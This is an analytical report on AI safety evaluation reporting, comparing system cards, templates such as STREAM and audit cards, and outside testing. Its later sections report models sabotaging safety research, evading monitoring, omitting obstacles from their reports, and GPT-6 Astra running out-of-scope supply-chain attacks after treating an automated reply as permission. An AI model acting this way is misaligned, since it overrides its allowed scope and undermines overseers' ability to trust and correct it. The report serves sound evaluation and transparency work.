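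The sheet records whether a developer described a test, not how well, and it may contain mistakes. It lists human and expert baselines among the details in Google's biology section, while Reed and colleagues found comparisons only with other Gemini models. The institute may have counted the experts who manually questioned the model as a baseline, or Google may have changed the card between the two reviews. An analyst who wants to cite either finding should check the card first.

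The sheet is also a year old, and Meta's reporting in particular has changed since. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Meta's report on Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4. In the Muse Spark report, Meta stated that the model had probably reached its high-risk category for chemistry and biology before safeguards, and argued that the safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Readers can see the risk before safeguards separately from the claimed effect of the safeguards, which they couldn't do with Llama 4.

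Samadi worked alone and gave no scores, so his article is closer to criticism than to measurement. He asks whether an outsider can follow a developer's reasoning from the measured behaviour to the threshold, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. Google's documents for Gemini 3 Pro pass this test only if the reader finds all of them. The short model card states that the model reached none of Google's critical levels, but the definitions and reasoning are in a separate safety report, and notes on the sources of the comparison scores are in a third document.

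### Results that outsiders cannot trace or repeat

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a comparison of that June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on model settings that customers can't buy. The centre found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

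When Simula published its summary, nobody outside Anthropic could have repeated any of the tests. A US export control order had barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had shut both models down for everyone in response. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the government lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added filters that block more hacking tasks. Anyone who tested Fable 5 after that tested a more restricted product than the one Anthropic launched with its system card.

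Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors'. It also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

The praise for comparisons with competitors also needs qualifying, because developers do not always run the competitors' tests themselves. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor that went through the coding results in the Fable 5 card, notes that Anthropic took its competitors' scores from their published cards and did not rerun the tests. Samadi found that Google did the same for some of the comparison scores for Gemini 3 Pro. Such tables are convenient, but they put results from different harnesses and levels of effort side by side, so an analyst should treat them as lists of references to other firms' cards.

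A developer can publish extensive documentation and still omit a detail that outsiders need to check it. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how developers disclose changes to models after release, uses GPT-5 as its example because OpenAI documented it thoroughly. The forty-page system card gives safety scores for several variants, which it calls "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers use dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI did not state which snapshot had produced the scores.

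The Future of Life Institute recorded that OpenAI ran its final biology tests for GPT-5 on the released version. OpenAI may well have tested the right model, but an outsider who wanted to confirm its scores wouldn't know which snapshot to use. *Silent Updates* also notes that OpenAI's terms of use restrict benchmarking by people who build competing systems, who are among those best able to do it.

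A model's system card may also contain little information about the products built on that model. An *agent* is a model equipped with software that lets it act for a user, for instance by browsing websites or running code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 of these products and found only four with a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the developers published no safety evaluations. Nine developers reported capability benchmark results for their agents, but often gave no safety results for the same products. Claude Code was the only agent for which the researchers found information in all eight of their safety categories. Moonshot AI and Manus provided it in one category each.

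### Setbacks under reassuring headlines

Simula's most serious criticism concerns where Anthropic placed unfavourable results in the Mythos 5 system card. The card includes findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the model. According to Simula, these findings show that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. The model was also worse at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and it handled conversations about self-harm less well. Simula calls the placement of these results the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

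In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". That can be true despite the sevenfold rise the British testers found. Anthropic based this claim on its own automated assessment, which combines many kinds of behaviour. If such an assessment averaged 20 behaviours and one of them rose from 1 to 7 percent, the average would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. The testers' finding came from a separate exercise and may not have been included in the average.

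Simula's summary has a similar weakness because it gives the ratio of seven without the two rates behind it. A rise from 0.1 to 0.7 percent and a rise from 10 to 70 percent would both be sevenfold, but a regulator would react very differently to them. An analyst should look up the rates and the number of trials in the card before repeating the figure.

Simula also criticises the hidden safeguard that weakened Fable 5's help with building advanced AI. Anthropic stated in the first version of the card that such safeguards "will not be visible to the user", so readers of the card knew about them, but users would have seen no notice when their requests were affected. Simula's summary leaves out that Anthropic soon replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible one.

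Simula found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the problem is industry-wide. Both firms have since reported bad results more prominently. In the executive summary of its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic states that the model responded safely to single harmful requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 and did worse in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. It also states that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of all the models it tested on computer tasks.

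In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes from the overview of OpenAI's newest system card. OpenAI reports that it found the models less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted what they refuse, and that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring in some of them. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for stating this plainly but thinks its countermeasures are inadequate.

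Announcements can still present a model more favorably than their footnotes do. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 in November, it called the model its most capable at finding software vulnerabilities, based on an internal test in which it found 10.2 percent more of them than Opus 5.5. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports a footnote in which Anthropic says the two models perform about equally on its other evaluations.

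### Subjects that developers avoid

The comparisons so far cover dangers that interest both developers and regulators. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines seven subjects that get less attention: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It draws on 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 183 post-release sources, most of the latter by outsiders.

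Reviewers scored each source from 0 to 3 on each subject. A source got 0 for not mentioning the subject, 1 for a vague statement that it had been checked, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' own reports averaged 0.72, and outside evaluations averaged 2.62.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers built their samples. They included developers' release reports regardless of what the reports covered, and scored them 0 on each subject they omitted. They found outside papers by searching for evaluations of the seven subjects, so a paper that covered none of them would not have been included. The averages show that developers often don't report on these subjects, but not that outsiders do better work when both study the same subject.

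The ranking of firms is almost the reverse of what the other reviews suggest. Meta averaged 1.18 and Google 1.17, ahead of OpenAI at 0.74 and Anthropic at 0.51. Anthropic, which the other reviewers praise for the detail of its safety tests, scored zero for environmental costs and for labour conditions. A firm may report openly on one topic and disclose little or nothing on another, so a general transparency ranking doesn't help an analyst assess a particular claim.

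Reporting on some of these subjects has also declined. Meta earned the top score for its reporting on bias with OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, released in 2022 and 2023, but scored 1 with Llama 4 in 2025. Reporting on environmental impact fell across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. These firms had published such figures before, so they evidently knew how to produce them.

The researchers interviewed people at several developers in September 2025 to find out why. One said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said the firm downplays bias in the current political climate. More important for a regulator, one interviewee said that developers often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product or affect business figures, or "if regulation forces us". The new state laws require large developers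 to report on catastrophic risks but let them choose whether to report on these seven subjects. The interviews were anonymous, and the researchers do not present them as representative.

### The limits of reviewing by reading

All these reviews depend on people deciding whether a paragraph in a long document counts as disclosure. Reed and colleagues did the most to control for this, using separate ratings and written reasons, but they still expect reasonable readers to disagree with some of their judgements. They also reviewed only benchmarks, leaving out trials with human participants and experts' attempts to misuse the model, which may be better evidence.

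*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), a recent comparison with looser methods, assessed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on five indicators of how much they disclose about monitoring their models' chains of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and developers read it, or have other models read it, to catch misbehaviour. A firm got a "partial" mark if, for example, it had reported on only one area or had published the information in a research paper instead of a system card.

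The researchers single out OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first for an ordinary model release in which a developer included a measure of how much reading the chain of thought helps a monitor. They acknowledge that they defined only the two ends of their five-point scale, and that two of the researchers assigned the scores without independent raters. They call their precise rankings indicative.

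Reviews also go out of date quickly. By the time this one appeared, OpenAI had published its card for GPT-6 Astra, which has 28 pages on how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. Reed and colleagues had warned that the three cards they reviewed might not represent later ones, and they had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. An analyst can rely on these reviews for a list of things to look for, but shouldn't assume that a firm's newest card has the same gaps as the one reviewed.

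### Three cards side by side

An analyst can make the same kind of comparison. The table below compares the three leading firms' cards on biology, one of the dangers for which all three report scores. It uses the cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026, and Google's June 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which two groups of reviewers have examined in detail. All three firms have released newer models since. "Check" marks a detail that the analyst would still have to look for in the full card or request from the developer.

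| Field | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Two long tasks on acquiring a dangerous virus | SecureBio's virology test, 322 questions | Early variant of SecureBio's virology test | OpenAI and Google, in part |
| Format | Scored from 0 to 1 | Select every true statement, no partial credit | Pick one correct answer | None |
| Model version | Earlier snapshot for "several" biology scores, without stating which | Check | No record that it was the released version | Unknown |
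| Safeguards | Helpful-only copy for those scores | Model refused some biology questions | Check | Anthropic and OpenAI differ |
| Attempts | Check | Several runs, or some questions left out | Check | Unknown |
| Baseline | Anthropic's own mark of 0.80 | Human experts, 22.1% | Other Gemini models, no human score | None |
| Interval | Check | Check; about 5 points either way by calculation | Given | Unknown |
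| Firm's conclusion | Lower biological threshold applies, higher one not reached | High | Below early-warning threshold | None |

No row is comparable across all three firms. Anthropic reports 0.81 and 0.87 and OpenAI reports 55.78 percent, but on different tests with different scales. OpenAI and Google used versions of the same test, but in formats so different that o3 scored 59 percent on one and 44 percent on the other. The conclusions in the last row can't be used to rank the models, because each refers to the firm's own threshold. Google's model is also more than a year older than the other two.

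The newest system cards are no easier to compare. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows separate groups of biology tests for the High and Critical thresholds and another group that is only informational. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the additions, including Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built Bio-Probe from 21 results that seven academics had not yet published. Keeping the results private protects the test from contamination, but it also prevents Anthropic and Google from running it on their own models.

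OpenAI's new model is also hard to compare with its old one. Mowshowitz reports that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while those on the Critical-level tests rose a little overall. The new model may be slightly worse at the easier tasks, or it may have recognised the tests and held back, which Mowshowitz considers possible. Reporting of safeguards has improved, at least in one outside tester's account. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing the same underlying model in several conditions, including with no biological safeguards and with all the safeguards of the released product. A developer that labelled every score this way would fill the safeguards row.

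Hacking offers a better chance of a ranking, because Anthropic and OpenAI both ran ExploitBench and both allowed five attempts at each software flaw. Mythos 5.1 produced a complete attack in 222 of 410 runs, or 54 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI counted the best of the five attempts. To compare the two, an analyst would have to convert one measure into the other. If f is the share of single runs that succeed, and g is the share of flaws for which at least one of five runs succeeds, then

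f ≤ g ≤ 5f, and g can't exceed 100 percent.

Mythos 5.1's success rate on the best of five attempts (g) could be anything from 54 to 100 percent. It would be 54 percent if the model always succeeded on some flaws and never on the rest, and 100 percent if its successes were spread as widely as possible. Astra's g is 100 percent, so its success rate on single runs (f) could be anything from 20 to 100 percent. Astra could therefore be well ahead of Mythos 5.1 on either measure, level with it on the best of five attempts, or well behind it on single runs. OpenAI is also unsure whether contamination inflated Astra's score, which weakens the comparison further.

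Readers therefore cannot rank the scores discussed here across firms, even where two firms ran the same test and documented it fairly well. Each firm could settle the ExploitBench question by publishing the number of successes for each flaw.

A shared leaderboard removes only some of these differences. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional work, not dangerous abilities. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. The leaderboard excluded the other nine because a fallback model had worked on them, presumably after Fable's filters blocked a request. OpenAI also ran Astra at a lower effort setting than Fable's, which if anything makes its lead more impressive.

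The nine tasks could account for most of Astra's lead. Suppose Astra scored 50 percent overall and earned full marks on all nine. Its average on the 113 tasks that both models completed would be 46 percent, and 4 points of its 5.5-point lead would come from tasks on which Fable had no score. If Astra did badly on the nine, its real lead is larger than OpenAI claimed. The leaderboard's operators could settle this by publishing Astra's average on the 113 shared tasks.

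## Standard reporting templates

System cards from different developers leave out different details because each developer decides what to publish. A reporting template, a fixed list of what a developer should disclose about each test, can close many of these gaps. If Anthropic and OpenAI had followed one in September 2026, Anthropic would have had to state which model snapshot produced each of its biology scores, and OpenAI would have had to state whether GPT-6 Astra's 55.78 percent on the virology test was an average of several runs.

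A template standardises disclosure, but developers still choose the tests and how much effort to put into them, so the two firms would still have run different tests. A template also can't ensure that the answers are true. A developer could fill in every field even if it had tested the wrong snapshot by mistake or lied about which one it tested.

### What STREAM requires

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published a template for one kind of test, benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Most of the team work at METR, SecureBio, Stanford or GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and they consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. Medicine already has such a checklist, called CONSORT, for reports of clinical trials. STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories, and each criterion has a minimum and a further requirement for full credit:

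| Category | Criteria | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability tested, and the kind of attacker and weapon it relates to | Why the test is a suitable measure, and its main limits |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions the model answered | Length of the original test, and how the developer chose the subset |
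| Model elicitation | 3 | Prompting methods, tools and number of samples | The limits on time or length, and example prompts if possible |
| Model performance | 3 | A confidence interval for the score | Number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Number of human participants and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Which results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered them in advance |

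A single benchmark does not normally have to meet all 28 criteria. Of the nine on test construction, three apply only when people mark the answers and three only when a model does. Which baseline criteria apply also depends on whether the developer tested humans. A multiple-choice test with no human baseline has 19 criteria to meet, while a test of long answers with one kind of grader and a human baseline has 23. The totals therefore varied between benchmarks when Reed and colleagues scored three cards that predate STREAM.

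A developer earns one point for meeting the minimum requirements and most or all of the others, half a point for meeting the minimum alone, and otherwise nothing. A card that gives the number of runs but no confidence interval therefore scores zero for uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues added the half point to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. They don't think outsiders can properly scrutinise a card unless it earns full marks on every criterion.

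Under STREAM, developers can get full marks without doing some checks, such as comparing an AI grader with human experts or repeating the test under different conditions, as long as they explain why they didn't do them. This makes sense for a reporting standard, since readers still learn that the checks weren't done. It also means that a developer can get a perfect score despite weak testing.

STREAM requires all the information to be in one document. A developer that uses another organisation's benchmark must reprint the human scores, not just cite the original paper. Google spread its definitions, reasoning and notes for Gemini 3 Pro over three documents, so it would lose credit under STREAM for whatever it left out of the main one.

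Some of the required details could help someone make a weapon. Developers may therefore redact parts of a sample question if the rest still shows how difficult the task is. They may also leave other sensitive details out of the card without losing credit if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body. Readers must then rely on that body's judgement, and a statement that it found the developer's methods sound is much more useful than one confirming only that it received the details.

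### A vague result, rewritten

Suppose Alder, the fictional firm, publishes this sentence: "Our model scored below human experts on an internal test of laboratory troubleshooting, and it does not reach our threshold for biological weapons." Under STREAM it would earn no points. The test is multiple choice and Alder has a human baseline, so 20 criteria apply. For full credit, Alder would have to publish something like this:

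| Category | Field | Alder's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Ability and threat | Advice on failed experiments, for a science graduate trying to grow a known virus. The test doesn't cover hands-on skill. |
| | What a score can show | Below 25 percent is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Any higher score calls for more testing. Alder set this line before the test. |
| | Sample question | One question and the model's answer, with the virus's name removed; typical of the test in difficulty and relevance |
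| Test construction | Number of questions | 200, drawn at random from 320 |
| | Format and scoring | Select every true statement from a list; no partial credit |
| | Answer key | Two virologists wrote it, two others checked it, and Alder dropped the questions on which they disagreed |
| Elicitation | Model version | The released version, and a helpful-only copy of it with about the same ability |
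| | Safeguards | Filters off for both. The released version refused 20 questions and the copy refused none. |
| | Effort | Best of three prompt designs, all printed in an appendix; no extra training; no web search; fixed limit on the length of reasoning |
| Performance | Scores | Average of 31 percent for the released version and 36 percent for the copy. Alder reports averages because an attacker can't easily tell good advice from bad. |
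| | Uncertainty | 25 to 37 percent and 29 to 43 percent (95 percent intervals); five runs each |
| | Other conditions | With web search, the copy scored 41 percent (34 to 48) |
| Baseline | Experts | 12 virologists with doctorates, recruited from two universities |
| | Experts' scores | Average of 34 percent (26 to 42); each expert answered 50 of the questions |
| | Experts' conditions | 30 minutes allowed per question and about 20 used; web search but no AI; hourly pay plus a bonus for high scores |
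| Interpretation | Conclusion | Below the threshold, mainly because of a separate laboratory trial. This test is minor evidence and doesn't support the conclusion by itself. |
| | What would have changed it | A gain of 15 points or more for novices in the laboratory trial; registered in advance with a government institute |
| | Forecast | Better tools may add a few points within six months. The next model will probably reach the threshold, because scores have risen with each release. |
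| | Time to consider results | Nine days between the last result and release |
| | Disagreements | Two of seven reviewers wanted the stronger safeguards anyway. The head of safety heard their case and overruled them. |

Alder's original sentence was accurate, since 31 is less than 34. But the model that scored 31 percent refused a tenth of the questions and had no web search, while the experts could search the web. The helpful-only copy with web search, which is the closest match to the experts' conditions, scored 41 percent. The intervals overlap, so the test doesn't show that the model beats the experts, but "below human experts" is misleading.

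None of the scores fell below 25 percent, Alder's threshold for ruling the ability out. The conclusion therefore depends on a laboratory trial that the original sentence didn't mention, and the analyst should ask for it next. She can also check Alder's margins of error. The rule of thumb 100/√n gives about 7 points for 200 questions, which matches the published intervals, so the intervals account for the choice of questions as well as differences between runs.

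She still can't tell whether 25 percent was a sensible threshold, whether the virologists made a real effort, or whether Alder ran the test at all.

### Building the record from published results

A template like STREAM works only if developers fill it in. Reuel and colleagues, who presented their Evaluation Cards in June 2026, point out that this kind of documentation has rarely caught on, partly because it duplicates work. They built software that assembles a record from public information, combining test results from a shared repository with benchmark descriptions that another tool has extracted from published papers and websites. The software also matches the different names that sources use for the same model, so that results for "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" are grouped together.

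Each score is labeled with five fields: the family of related benchmarks, any composite index that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the split (a subset of the questions), and the metric (the scoring rule). Leaderboards usually give only the model, the benchmark's name and a number. With all five fields, o3's 59 percent on the single-answer virology test and its 44 percent on the harder form would be listed under different metrics, so readers couldn't easily confuse them.

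The software then adds four signals to the scores:

- Reproducibility: whether the settings that someone would need to rerun the test are public.
- Completeness: how many of 28 fields, which are not the same as STREAM's 28 criteria, the public documentation of the benchmark fills.
- Provenance: whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks are associated with the benchmark.
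- Comparability: whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5 percent between setups or between organisations, and which settings differed.

The software shows researchers the name of each missing setting. Officials can choose a plainer view, with sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The software gives no grades or rankings.

Reuel and colleagues ran it on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the abstract's figure; the body of the paper gives 101,955). Basic settings were missing most often. The maximum output length was missing for 95.6 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was missing for 93.9 percent. No entry for an agent test recorded the plan or the limits that the tester had set for the agent.

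On 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and third parties had reported on, third parties filled in an average of 16.6 percent of the basic fields, and developers filled in none. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of its documentation fields filled in, and no one had linked to a preregistered plan.

These figures may overstate how much developers leave undisclosed. The software reads databases and leaderboards, so it could miss a setting that a developer reported in a system card. The finding that organisations' scores differed in about half the cases comes from only 181 groups of scores. The 5 percent cut-off also doesn't account for chance, so two careful testers could trigger the warning on a short test. The tool provides better evidence that published scores are hard to trace than that any particular score is wrong.

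### Who did the testing

Evaluation Cards record whether an outsider reported a score, but not who chose the outsider, who paid, or how much access the developer allowed. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for reporting this context. The paper uses "audit" for any formal evaluation, including a developer's own, but most of the template's questions are especially important when an outsider does the evaluation.

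An audit card covers six subjects: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each, the evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. They should also state what would make the findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

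Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and pay. None stated what would make its findings out of date. Seven of the 20 came from METR, Apollo Research or the UK's AISI. All seven scored zero for selection and pay, and only three gave any information about access. Readers of those reports would have had trouble judging how independent the evaluators were or whether they had enough time to find a problem.

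Only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined required or recommended that evaluators report their access and resources.

### The official forms

The European code comes closest to an official template for safety results. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the "Model Report" that a signatory sends to the AI Office before release must include the system prompt and describe the model, each version the firm offers, and how those versions differ in their safeguards and risks. This information would largely answer an analyst's first question, whether the tested model is the one on sale.

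The firm must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators contributed to the decision. It must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold, a requirement that resembles STREAM's criterion on results that would have changed the conclusion. The justification must include a safety margin that accounts for possible errors in the assessment, such as too little elicitation.

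According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the public summary contains only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, so an outside analyst may learn less from it than from a good system card.

The EU has fill-in forms, but for duties other than reporting safety test results. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a Model Documentation Form for all general-purpose models. The chapter that accompanies the form leaves the extra documentation for models with systemic risk to the code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025). The Commission also published a template for reporting serious incidents in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Signatories meet in a taskforce,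 which the AI Office chairs, to agree on how to apply the code. The taskforce's July 2026 meeting dealt partly with the safety chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). It would be a natural place to agree on a common format for test results.

US guidance is less settled. Reuel and colleagues cite AI 800-2, an initial public draft that the US standards institute NIST issued in January 2026. The draft doesn't require developers to report in a particular way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published papers on interpreting test results and handling hazardous information, which McCaslin and colleagues cite in support of several STREAM criteria.

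### Objections to a standard form

Developers might fill in every field of a template with a bland sentence. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For instance, they ask about the question-writers' experience and whether someone else reviewed the answers, rather than whether a card describes how the developer built the test. Empty answers to specific questions are easier to spot. But some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, and McCaslin and colleagues admit that readers often can't tell when a developer has wrongly skipped one.

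Readers may also mistake a complete report for good testing. A firm that fully documented a ten-question quiz would outscore one that ran an excellent test and described it badly. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a card can meet their standard even if its tests are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe. These warnings may not be enough, because STREAM produces scores and people use scores to rank things. Audit cards carry the same risk. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring rule, a report would get full marks on review if it stated, with reasons, that nobody had reviewed the work. An analyst can avoid the mistake by using a template only to decide whether she has enough information to begin assessing the test.

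A standard could also fix poor methods in place while the science is young. STREAM reduces this risk by prescribing what to report but not how to test, and McCaslin and colleagues call it version 1 and expect to revise it. However, it covers benchmarks but not trials with human participants, so if regulators required STREAM alone, firms might put their effort into the tests that earn points. A regulator could reduce these risks by requiring the current version of a template instead of writing its fields into law, and by asking firms to describe every type of evidence they relied on.

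Most of the fields are harmless, so hazardous detail is a limited obstacle to reporting. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of questions, the width of a confidence interval or the number of days before release. Sample questions and jailbreak methods are riskier. The arrangement with an independent body covers them, but this works only if that body has the staff and expertise to examine what it receives.

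The burden of reporting would fall most heavily on small firms. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, provided the developer had done the work. Recruiting experts for a baseline is expensive, so STREAM lets a developer whose model is not at the frontier compare it with a stronger model instead. The European code allows small and medium-sized firms to give less detail, and the American state laws already exempt smaller firms from reporting test results. Small evaluators may find reporting harder, since Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that audit cards would take time from organisations that have little to spare.

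### Who has committed to a template

Developers have made their clearest commitments to the European Model Report. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, though only the few that make the most advanced models have to write the reports. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the reporting requirement. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

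STREAM has no comparable list of signatories. People from AI companies commented on drafts, but that doesn't commit their employers to using it. Evaluation Cards don't require developers to sign up, although the records would be more complete if firms published their settings in machine-readable form, as Illinois will require for their summaries.

An analyst can use a reporting template even if the developer hasn't adopted one. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page form with blanks for the model, test, graders, score and baseline. Analysts can choose the one result that matters for their decision and send the developer the form to complete for it.

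## Repeat tests and audits by outsiders

A completed template contains only what the developer chose to write in it. To check whether a result is true, someone else has to rerun the test or examine the developer's records. How much an outsider can establish depends mainly on their access, which ranges from using an ordinary customer account to working inside the company.

### Rerunning a test on the public model

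Anyone with an account can test a released model on a benchmark if the benchmark's questions are public. This costs little, the developer can't veto the result, and the result can refute a reassuring claim. Suppose Alder reports 31 percent on its troubleshooting test, and an outsider gets 45 percent from the released model on the same questions. Unless the gap is due to chance, the model can do more than Alder reported. If the outsider gets 20 percent, she learns much less, because Alder may have prompted the model better, or the product's filters may have blocked some questions.

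Filters interfere most with outside tests on the subjects that worry regulators most. An outsider who ran a hacking test on Fable 5.1 would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8, the older model that receives the requests Anthropic's filters catch. Refusals also interfere, so FAR.AI's researchers had to word their chemistry questions mildly. A rerun in December can't confirm a score from September if the developer has changed the model or its filters in between.

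In their proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that public testing will probably reveal less as models improve. They expect firms to keep some dangerous models in-house, to give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails, and to publish less about their safeguards so that criminals can't exploit the details. They also want legal protection for researchers who probe models in good faith and follow established practices.

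### One developer testing another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. The models were already on sale, but each firm relaxed some external filters for the other's testers, which gave them slightly better access than customers have. A rival also has private tests, skilled staff and no commercial reason to be lenient.

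OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse than its own models or o3. Neither firm tried to reproduce any score from the other's system cards, so the exercise couldn't confirm or refute those scores.

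OpenAI cautioned that the comparisons were not like for like because each firm knew its own models better. A competitor might also gain from making a rival's model look bad, while two firms that expect to test each other again might test less strictly. Most rivals would need an invitation to test OpenAI's models, because OpenAI limits benchmarking by competitors.

### Testing before release, without safeguards

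Some outsiders receive a model before its release with the filters off, to measure what it can do and not just what the product allows. They can use tests the developer has never seen, but they rely on the developer to give them the version it will release and have to fit its timetable. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

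AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra differed greatly from the developer's. AISI gave the model a security test inside a simulation and recorded whether it attacked software outside the scope of the test. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people's programs depend on. With OpenAI's hacking filters off, Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

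OpenAI's own results, by contrast, favoured Astra. OpenAI wrote that Astra was "significantly less likely" than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in its browsing and workplace tests. Astra also did better in the company's test of whether a model attacks targets without permission. The security vendor Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

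Chance is unlikely to explain AISI's result. The percentages fit 14 attacks in 48 runs for one model and 3 in 48 for the other. If those were the counts, two models equally prone to attack would show a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. More likely, the two organisations tested different situations, and Astra behaves better than Sol in some and worse in others. OpenAI's results may all be correct, but an analyst can no longer take them as evidence that Astra oversteps less than Sol in general.

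AISI's figure also depends on the test setup. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra's rate might have been lower if the reply had been "no". When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

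Outside testers and OpenAI agreed more closely about Astra's hacking ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security lab that tests models for developers, compared it with Sol on tasks that have a checkable goal but no planted flaw:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

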